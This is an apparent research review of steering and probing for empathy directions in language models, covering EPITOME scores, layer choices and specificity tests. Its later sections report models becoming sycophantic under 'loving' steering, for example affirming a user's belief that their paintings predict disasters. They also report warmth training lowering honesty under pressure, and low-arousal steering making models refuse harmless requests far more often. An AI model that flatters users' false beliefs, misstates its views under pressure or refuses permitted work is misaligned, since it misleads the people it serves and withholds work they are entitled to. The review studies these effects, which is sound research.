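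The prompts probably test sentiment more than empathy. After "The floods destroyed entire villages", the right answer is "devastating", and after the news that a child was killed, the wrong answer is "fine". A model could pass by matching bad words to bad events, without any concern for the speaker. A better pair of answers would both be negative, such as "heartbreaking" and "pathetic" after a friend says they cried for a week. Prompts with good news would also help, because the kind answer to them is a positive word.

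The last-15-tokens result may also follow from the design. The emotional prompts are 50 tokens long, and the first 35 are an instruction. If that instruction is the same in both runs, its activations are identical, so $h_A - h_B$ is zero and the method can't assign those tokens any influence. The strongest signal for the emotional tasks was in the embeddings and the first few layers. Swapping "floods" for another word would shift the prediction whatever the topic, so these early layers look more like the place where the event enters the model than a source of empathy.

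The researchers then chose α by a different standard, the positive sentiment of the replies, and stopped raising α when further gains reduced fluency too much. At α = 2, the probability of positive sentiment had risen from 0.50 to 0.92 and perplexity from 18 to 55. "That's devastating" would score poorly on this measure, although it is the right answer in the first stage.

### Whether readers notice

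Chebrolu and colleagues have the only human ratings that favor steering. Three annotators, who didn't know which method had produced each reply, rated 200 items from the emotional conversations on a five-point scale. For the 88 items with a single reply, the averages were:

| Condition | Emotional quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at one layer | 3.50 | 3.53 |
| Steering at all layers | 2.61 | 2.76 |
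| No steering | 2.38 | 2.54 |
| Instruction to be supportive | 2.22 | 2.20 |

Localized steering was significantly better than global steering on emotional quality and overall, and better than the instruction overall. The paper reports no significant advantage over the unsteered model, although that gap (0.99 overall) is larger than the gap over global steering (0.77). The larger gap probably missed significance because some conditions had as few as 10 items. The comparison with the unsteered model matters most for empathy, and the evidence on it is promising but unsettled.

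The advantage over global steering is also less informative than it looks. The global version added the same vector, computed at one early layer, to all 32 layers and every token. The total change was therefore much larger, and most layers were steered in a direction computed at a different layer. A fairer comparison would steer at one layer that the patching didn't pick, such as layer 15. "Emotional quality" is also not quite empathy, since it measures whether the tone fits the situation, is in proportion and stays consistent, so a cheerful reply about a walk could score 5.

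Chebrolu and colleagues report that the effects grow about twentyfold in longer conversations and suggest that steering builds on itself over several turns, but their automatic scores don't support this. The share of positive replies rose from 0.33 in the baseline to about 0.78 whether steering was applied in both turns or in neither, so steering didn't cause the rise. The human ratings for these conversations showed no significant differences.

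Jisun's six volunteers each compared eight pairs of steered and unsteered Qwen replies. They preferred the steered reply 13 times and the unsteered one 16 times, and saw no difference 19 times. The panel had also failed to pick out deliberately warmer replies, so this is weak evidence either way. Ha and colleagues collected no human ratings, and Cadile reports none for steered replies.

### Removing a direction from Gemma

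Only one of Jisun's ablations had a clear effect: removing Gemma's direction for understanding (Recognition) from every layer while the model replied to 50 prompts. GPT-4o's rating of cognitive empathy, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell by 0.40 more than it did when removing random directions. The replies also shrank from an average of 100 words to 66.

Because GPT-4o scores longer replies higher, being 34 words shorter should lower the score by about 0.23 points. That leaves a drop of 0.17. Comparing replies to the same prompt reduces it to 0.13, with an interval from −0.35 to +0.08, which includes zero. Most of the drop in GPT-4o's scores could therefore come from the shorter replies.

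The EPITOME classifier gives a different result. Its score for Interpretations (IP) fell from 0.31 to 0.11, and adjusting for length hardly changed the size of the drop (0.20 before, 0.19 after), as expected, since replies averaging 66 words would mostly still fill the classifier's 64-token window. The drop is about as large as Gemma's whole natural gap on IP (0.21). This means the classifier's average confidence that a reply contains a strong interpretation fell from roughly 15% to 5%.

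The evidence favors some real effect, since it still appears on the better-controlled measure, but it is unclear what Gemma lost. The classifier overrates certain stock phrases, so an ablation that only removed a few of them would produce the same drop. The direction also comes from layer 40, the second-to-last of Gemma's 42 layers, where activations are closely tied to the choice of the next word, so removing it everywhere may just make certain phrases less likely. Adjusting for length could instead hide part of the effect, because expressing understanding takes words and Gemma may have written less because it had less to say about the person.

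Jisun found no comparable drop in Llama or Qwen. Those tests used only 15 prompts, enough to detect changes of about one point or more, so they could have missed an effect the size of Gemma's.

### The disagreement over understanding

Ha and colleagues report that steering raises IP, sometimes by a large amount. At layer 15 and α = 2, the classifier's score rose by 1.08 in Llama and 1.36 in Mistral. Jisun steered Llama toward the same EPITOME mechanism, using the same kind of classifier, and found no gain and, if anything, a slight drop of 0.11.

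The layer can't explain this, because Jisun steered Llama at layer 15 as well as 16. Other differences might:

| | Ha and colleagues | Jisun |
|---|---|---|
| Token that supplies the direction | Last token of a finished reply | Last token before the model writes the next turn |
| Largest push, in gaps | 2 | 3 to 6 |
| Tokens steered | The newest token at each step | Every token |
| How the model picks words | Random sampling | Always the likeliest word |
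| Classifier output | A label of 0, 1 or 2 | An average level between 0 and 2 |

Jisun's push was larger than Ha and colleagues', so a weak push doesn't explain Jisun's null result. Ha and colleagues' classifier explains the size of their gains better than it explains the disagreement. They note that their IP classifier effectively gives only 0 or 2, so each reply that crosses the threshold adds two points. Llama's gain of 0.32 at α = 1 therefore means that about 16% of its replies switched, and Mistral's gain of 1.36 at α = 2 means that about 68% did. A reply already near the threshold could cross it after a small change in wording. But if two thirds of the replies had switched, an averaged score would have risen too, so Jisun's steering must have changed the replies in a different way.

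The most likely remaining cause is the direction itself. A direction taken from the end of a finished reply could capture the style of Reddit replies that crowdworkers labeled as understanding, such as agreeing or sharing a similar experience. In one example from Ha and colleagues, someone writes that they lay down on the grass for a while and enjoyed it. The steered reply begins "I completely agree with you" and then describes how calming nature is. Steering raised the IP label from 0 to 2. The 2 is arguably correct under EPITOME's rules because the reply paraphrases the post, but the reply hardly reflects what this person felt.

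Ratings from the model judge, GPT-5-mini, support this reading. Given the same EPITOME instructions, its IP ratings changed by at most 0.15 at any positive strength, and fell slightly for Qwen. The changes were small partly because it already rated unsteered replies near the top of the scale. But at α = −1, where the ratings had plenty of room to drop, they fell by only 0.085 for Llama and rose slightly for the other two models. If the direction controlled how much understanding a reply expresses, steering against it should have lowered the ratings more.

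Neither study shows that steering can make a model express more understanding. Ha and colleagues changed something that their classifier counts as understanding, and Jisun treats the question as unmeasurable with the available classifier. An easy next step would be to score the replies from Ha and colleagues with Jisun's judges, whose scale runs to 7. Trained raters would be better, though even experts agree only modestly on IP.

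### Why the methods name different layers

The table collects the layers from these studies, along with two studies of emotion recognition for comparison.

| Method | Model | Layer | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (Chebrolu and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 and 3 | Choice between two next words |
| Steering sweep (Ha and colleagues) | Llama, Qwen, Mistral | 15 | EPITOME scores of replies |
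| Probe with correction for wording (Jisun) | Llama | 5 (warmth), 16 (understanding) | Separation of peer-support replies |
| Same | Qwen | 17 (warmth), 18 (understanding) | Same |
| Same | Gemma | 12 (warmth), 40 (understanding) | Same |
| Steering (Jisun) | Llama, Qwen | 10, 17 | Classifier's warmth score |
| Probe (Cadile) | Phi-3, Qwen, Dolphin | 12, 16, 8 or 12 | Separation of game responses |
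| Steering (Cadile) | Qwen | 16 | Undefined success rate |
| Probe (Bollepally and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-3B | 11 | Ten emotions in descriptions |
| Patching of attention outputs (Tak and colleagues) | 16-layer Llama | 9 to 11 | Emotion named as the next word |

Much of the spread in layers comes from differences in what each method measures. Patching between two prompts favors the layers where their differences first matter, which can be very early when the prompts differ in a few vivid words. Steering needs a layer where the concept has already formed but enough layers remain to turn it into a reply, which favors the middle layers. A probe can work best at a layer where intervening does almost nothing. In Llama, for example, warmth separated best at layer 5 after the correction for wording, but steering there hardly changed the text. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores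 Identify?* (2026) makes the same point about sparse features, where a stronger detection signal doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect from intervening.

Some of the agreement is also weaker than it looks. Ha and colleagues used layer 15 in all three models, but it is halfway through Llama and Mistral and 57% of the way through Qwen, so the same layer number is a different relative depth. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) assumes the location in advance, steering the whole middle third of each model because earlier work found emotion there. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) finds that the sparse features with causal effects on naming emotions are in the middle-to-late layers, later than most of the empathy results.

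There may also be no single right answer. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that can work out by themselves which of two people in a sentence receives something. They found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both did this perfectly and shared only 96 connections. Their search deliberately penalized overlap, so this doesn't show how the model normally divides the work. But if a simple grammatical task like this has several workable mechanisms, two methods could locate empathy in different layers and both find something the model can use.

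A direct comparison would use one model, one set of texts and one score. In Llama-3.1-8B, a researcher could build directions at layers 2, 5, 10, 15 and 16 from the same peer-support replies and push along each by the same number of gaps. They could also patch between warm and cold versions of the same conversation, and score whole replies in every test. None of the four steering studies does this, so the disagreement between layer 2 and layer 15 could still come entirely from the difference between choosing a word and writing a reply.

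## Checking that the direction is specific to empathy

A direction can raise an empathy score without making replies more empathic, because the score also rises with things that usually accompany empathy. For example, steering might make the reply about the dog longer, more cheerful, quicker to agree with the user, and more likely to end in a question, and any one of these changes might raise the score. The direction is specific to empathy only to the extent that it avoids such off-target effects.

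To rule out a rival explanation, a researcher needs a situation where it and empathy would lead to different results.

| Rival explanation | Test that separates it from empathy |
|---|---|
| Positive tone | Steer replies to bad news. Pleasantness should bring cheerful words, and empathy should bring sorrow or concern. |
| General warmth | Steer replies to people who need no comfort. Empathy should rise more for a user in distress. |
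| Agreement with the user | Have the user insist on a false claim and count how often the steered model gives in. |
| Reply length | Compare steered and unsteered replies of equal length. |
| Question marks | Delete the questions from steered replies, add bland ones to unsteered replies, and score both again. |
| Less focus on the task | Give the model a task and nobody in need. Empathy should leave it working. |

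*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* has a good set-up for the agreement test. The user makes a false claim, the model corrects it, and the user pushes back. If the model then accepts the claim, that is factual sycophancy. In the opinion version, the model starts neutral, then endorses the user's view as its own. Because the model has already taken a position, a researcher can see whether steering makes it abandon that position.

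Researchers have run few of these tests on empathy directions. The most careful is Jisun's adjustment for reply length in Gemma. Jisun's results also partly address whether the direction is just general warmth. The gain in Emotional Reactions (ER) came from the emotional prompts, and the factual ones contributed about zero. The gain therefore looks like a response to distress, although the classifier may not detect slightly warmer wording in a factual answer. Ha and colleagues mention a light check on length and question marks but give no figures. They treat steering toward Explorations (EX) as control over the classifier's label, not as evidence that the model explores the person's feelings more deeply.

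In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) split jealousy into two causes: another person doing better, and the contest mattering to one's sense of self. For each cause, they generated 200 pairs of scenes that differ in that cause but share the same domain, relationship and sentence structure. They also built a placebo direction for whether the scene takes place on a Tuesday or a Thursday. This is a harder test than a random direction, because the model represents weekdays and the placebo comes from the same procedure. If a weekday direction raised ER as much as an empathy direction, the gain could not be attributed to empathy.

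### Three overlapping directions

Ha and colleagues built a separate direction for each EPITOME mechanism, which lets them check whether steering one moves the others. These are the cosines between the directions at layer 15:

| Pair | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER and EX | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| ER and IP | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| EX and IP | −0.45 | −0.46 | −0.53 |

Warmth and questions are nearly perpendicular, and both point partly away from Interpretations (IP), the score for understanding. Pushing an activation one unit along the EX direction moves it about half a unit backward along the IP direction. The scores after steering at α = 1 mostly fit this:

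| Direction added | Model | Change in ER | Change in EX | Change in IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | Llama | +0.080 | +0.010 | −0.150 |
| ER | Qwen | +0.100 | +0.115 | 0.000 |
| ER | Mistral | +0.120 | −0.010 | −0.080 |
| EX | Llama | −0.225 | +0.570 | −0.060 |
| EX | Qwen | −0.015 | +0.120 | −0.020 |
| EX | Mistral | −0.040 | +0.050 | −0.110 |

Some off-target changes are larger than the intended ones. In Llama, the ER direction lowered IP by nearly twice as much as it raised ER, and in Qwen it raised EX slightly more than ER. The smaller changes could be due to chance, since the uncertainty on a single change is roughly ±0.07 for ER and ±0.15 for IP.

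The cosines don't explain the largest off-target effect. The ER and EX directions point slightly the same way, yet steering with EX lowered ER in all three models, most of all in Llama. Ha and colleagues suggest that the question takes up space in the reply that would otherwise go to sympathy. An experiment without steering supports this explanation. When they told Qwen to reflect the person's situation and ask one open question, EX rose from 0.04 to 1.70, ER fell from 1.37 to 0.90, and the average reply shrank from 127 tokens to 69. Llama's ER didn't fall with the same instruction, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

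The negative cosines are due in large part to the data. Peer supporters who do one of the three things often leave out the others, so a group of replies chosen for high EX can also differ from the low group in IP. Ha and colleagues rebuilt Llama's directions from groups with identical mixes of the other two labels. The cosine between ER and IP went from −0.40 to −0.12, and the one between EX and IP from −0.41 to −0.14. Steering with EX now lowered ER by 0.05 instead of 0.12. Each direction still raised its own score by about as much as before.

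About two thirds of the opposition between the directions therefore came from which replies people wrote on Reddit. This result comes from one run on one model, but it weakens the paper's conclusion that the three mechanisms share structure inside the model. With matched groups, the mechanisms look more like three separate directions.

### A sign flip that follows from algebra

Ha and colleagues also "residualized" the directions, subtracting from each one whatever the other two could account for. In Llama, this changed the cosine between ER and IP from −0.29 to +0.29 and the one between EX and IP from −0.45 to +0.45. The procedure would flip the sign for almost any vectors, but Ha and colleagues attribute the flip to a substantial component that the three directions share.

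Take two directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1 with cosine $c$. The residuals are $u - cv$ and $v - cu$, and each has length $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. Their cosine is

$$\frac{(u - cv)\cdot(v - cu)}{1 - c^2} = \frac{c - c - c + c^3}{1 - c^2} = -c$$

For example, $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (-0.6, 0.8)$ have cosine −0.6. The residuals are (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8), and their cosine is +0.6. Each residual is perpendicular to the other original direction, but the two residuals aren't perpendicular to each other. With three directions, the cosine between residuals $i$ and $j$ is

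$$-\frac{c_{ij} - c_{ik}\,c_{jk}}{\sqrt{(1 - c_{ik}^2)(1 - c_{jk}^2)}}$$

Putting Llama's three original cosines into this formula gives 0.06, 0.29 and 0.45, which match the published residualized values. The formula also reproduces the values for Qwen and Mistral, except for one that comes out at 0.02 instead of 0.03 because of rounding. The residualized cosines therefore add no information about the models to the original ones. To separate two directions, a researcher should leave one unchanged and subtract from the other its projection onto the first.

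Ha and colleagues tested the residuals by rescaling them to their original lengths and steering Llama with them. The gain in ER didn't shrink, the gain in EX fell from 0.57 to 0.48, and the gain in IP halved from 0.32 to 0.16. The rescaled IP residual still has a cosine of about 0.86 with the original direction, so the geometry alone would suggest a smaller loss. But the loss amounts to 16 of 200 replies changing label, which is close to what chance could produce.

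### Crossing two directions with two scores

Jisun compared the directions for warmth and understanding by scoring each on both ER and IP. The table gives the change in the classifier's scores between α = 0 and α = 8, except that the figures for Gemma's understanding direction are for α = 4, because its text breaks down at 8:

| Model | Warmth direction: ER | Warmth direction: IP | Understanding direction: ER | Understanding direction: IP |
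|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.29 | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.11 | −0.22 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Gemma-2-9b | +0.05 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.15 |

In a direct comparison, the warmth direction raised ER more than the understanding direction did, by 0.31 in Qwen and 0.14 in Llama. In Gemma the difference was −0.01. Subtracting the table's columns gives slightly different gaps (0.38, 0.18 and 0.01) but the same pattern. So in Qwen and Llama, the warmth direction has a larger effect on ER than another direction from the same data. It also doesn't raise every empathy score, because IP fell.

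In the Gemma comparison, the comparison direction produced broken text with a low ER at α = 8, which made the warmth direction look better by 0.35. At α = 4 that advantage disappeared. A specificity test can therefore give a false pass if the comparison direction breaks the text.

Jisun concedes that the test can't separate added empathy from added emotional language. The classifier makes this harder, because its ER scores hardly changed when Jisun hid the prompts. It would probably give a tender reply the same score whether or not it suited the person. A researcher could pair each steered reply with someone else's message and ask trained raters whether it still seems kind. If their ratings didn't drop, the direction would be adding emotional language rather than a response to the particular person.

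### What a persona prompt changes

If a direction represents a model's empathy, then anything that changes that empathy should move the model's activations along the direction. Ha and colleagues tested this with short persona prompts, using "You are a person" as the baseline. "You are a cynical person" lowered ER by 0.55 in Llama, 0.74 in Qwen and 0.39 in Mistral. "You are an empathetic person" raised it by 0.10 to 0.18, about as much as steering at α = 1 or slightly more. "You are a psychotherapist" lowered ER in all three models, so a high ER score isn't the same as professional empathy.

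They then measured how much the persona changed the average activation over the reply at layer 15. With $\bar d$ for that change and $Q$ for three perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the ER, EX and IP directions, the share that the directions capture is

$$f = \frac{\lVert Q^\top \bar d \rVert^2}{\lVert \bar d \rVert^2}$$

Averaged over ten personas, $f$ was 2.6% in Llama, 3.1% in Qwen and 3.0% in Mistral. Three random directions would capture less than 0.1%, so the overlap is well above chance, but about 97% of the change lies elsewhere.

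That 97% is weaker evidence than it sounds. A persona changes opinions, vocabulary and style along with empathy, so most of the change would lie outside even a perfect empathy direction. Nine of the ten personas also moved Llama's ER by less than 0.2, so the average mostly reflects prompts that hardly affected warmth. Because $f$ compares squared lengths, 3% means the captured part is about 17% as long as the whole change.

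Movement along the ER direction alone is more informative. The cosine between the activations and that direction changed by at most 0.055 across all personas and models, and it barely changed for most personas. Direct steering moved the cosine and the score together in Llama and Mistral, and the cynical persona came closest to doing the same. Cynicism may therefore lower warmth partly along this direction, while the other personas seem to change warmth in some other way.

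Steering also did not remove a difference between personas. Llama's ER score was 1.14 with the persona "a person" and 1.03 with "a black person". Adding the ER direction raised these scores to 1.26 and 1.08.

These results support the claim that the ER direction can be used to raise a model's warmth score. Calling it the model's empathy would also require that much of the ordinary variation in the model's warmth come through this direction. Ha and colleagues could test that by keeping the cynical prompt and setting the projection onto the direction back to its value under "You are a person". If most of the lost warmth returned, the cynical prompt would be lowering warmth mainly through this direction.

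### Whether the direction is mostly pleasantness

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for valence (pleasantness) and arousal (intensity) in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. They built a direction for each of 27 emotions from labeled texts, then found the axes along which these directions vary most. In Llama, the main axis alone correlated at up to 0.89 with the model's own ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Combining several axes gave correlations of 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, though fitting several axes to only 27 points is bound to give a high correlation.

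An empathy direction could simply be a pleasantness direction. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the main axis of variation among Claude's emotion vectors tracks human ratings of pleasantness (r = 0.81) but accounts for only 26% of the variation, so most of the difference between emotion vectors is something else. Empathy also seems to involve more than pleasantness, because EPITOME gives the reply "I feel really sad for you" full marks for warmth.

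Neither study measured an EPITOME direction. But Sun and colleagues, Ha and colleagues, and Jisun all used Llama-3.1-8B, so a researcher could take the ER direction at layer 15 of that model and compute its cosine with the valence (pleasantness) axis at the same layer. The squared cosine is the share of the ER direction that lies along that axis. Steering with what is left after removing the valence component would show whether ER still rises.

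Arousal is another possible confound. Sun and colleagues found that sycophancy on three benchmarks rose almost steadily as they steered toward higher arousal and fell as they steered toward lower arousal, while random directions had no systematic effect. Steering toward lower arousal also made the models refuse more often, raising refusals from 20% to 86% on one set of harmless requests. They attribute this to typical words of refusal, such as "can't" and "sorry", lying in a different part of the valence-arousal plane from "sure" and "here". "Sorry" is also the first word of many condolences, so an empathy direction could make a model more likely to refuse. Refusals of harmless requests would be easy to add to the off-target tests.

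### Warmth and agreement with the user

Sofroniew and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to put a user's approval ahead of accuracy, in Claude's replies to users with very unlikely beliefs. One user thought their late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The "loving" vector was strongly active where Claude said the user was finding comfort in a meaningful pattern, and less active where it gently explained that brains are good at finding patterns.

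Steering shows that this relationship is causal. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user was frightened because their paintings seemed to predict disasters. Without steering, Claude explained the coincidences, suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness, and said the fear was worth addressing. With "loving" added at a tenth of the typical activation length, it told the user not to fear their gift. With "loving" subtracted, it rejected the belief more bluntly than it had without steering.

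The unsteered reply takes the fear seriously and still disagrees with the belief, so a reply can be empathetic without agreeing. But EPITOME has no penalty for endorsing a delusion, and a reply that calls the experience deeply meaningful could score well on it. The "happy" and "calm" vectors also have the same effect as "loving", which suggests that pleasantness may be responsible. The effect of "calm" conflicts with the result from Sun and colleagues, because calm is a low-arousal emotion and should have reduced sycophancy. The two studies used different models and tests, and neither reconciles the findings.

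In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built directions for warmth and sycophancy in Llama 2 7B and steered the model along both. Language models generated their warmth examples, and the scores run from 0 to 100.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Against sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Toward warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
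| Both, ordinary directions | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, after orthogonalizing | 51.5 | 42.0 |

Adding warmth didn't make the model more sycophantic, though its sycophancy score was already 85, which left little room for an increase. Reducing sycophancy lowered warmth by more than half, from 61.5 to 30. Ogasawara and colleagues then changed the coordinates so that each trait has its own axis, and conclude that this mostly separates the two. There is reason to doubt this, because adding an amount to one of the new coordinates and converting back adds that trait's original vector. With equal pushes, it is the same edit as ordinary steering. Warmth was 42 instead of 30 in the new coordinates, probably because they pushed by different amounts. That is still far below the unsteered 61.5, even with a push toward warmth, so the link between the traits isn't just an overlap between two vectors.

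*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a rating scale for cases without a right answer, found that people associate one facet of sycophancy, excitement, with positive impressions of a model, but not another facet, obsequiousness. Human ratings of kindness could therefore reward some sycophancy, so a test of whether the direction is specific to empathy needs a separate rating for sycophancy.

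### Training a model to be warm

There is more evidence from training that making a model warmer can also make it less accurate, though training changes a model far more than adding one direction does. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on conversations in which they had rewritten the model's replies to be warmer. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, or 7.0 after adjusting for answer length. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

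Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same conversations. The cold-trained models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth, not training itself, caused the damage. But the instructions for the warm rewrites, printed in the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, call for reassurance, an informal style, and the manner of a trusted friend as well as empathy and validation of the user's feelings. Reassurance alone could explain some wrong medical answers.

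Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations and included a version with the original replies, which had no added warmth. Training on the original replies often lowered scores as much as training on warm ones, or more. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 0.39 to 0.25 with the original replies, but was 0.41 with warm ones. They attribute the declines to the mismatch between chat data and test questions. Their results conflict with those of the cold control, perhaps because the cold replies were short and direct, which may suit such tests, and because Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations.

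Their second experiment used 4,803 examples closer to the tests, and most of the losses disappeared. One remained. On MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief, uniformly warm training lowered honesty in all three models:

| Model | Before training | Warm everywhere | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
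| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Every model also did worse when trained on replies that were always warm than on replies whose tone suited the task. The training prompts were the same, so the tone of the replies is the likely cause. With only 125 questions, Llama's fall from 0.50 to 0.27 is the only one clearly larger than chance would explain. The sycophancy test in the same experiment could hardly have detected any harm, because the models resisted the user's view on only 4% to 6% of its questions even before training.
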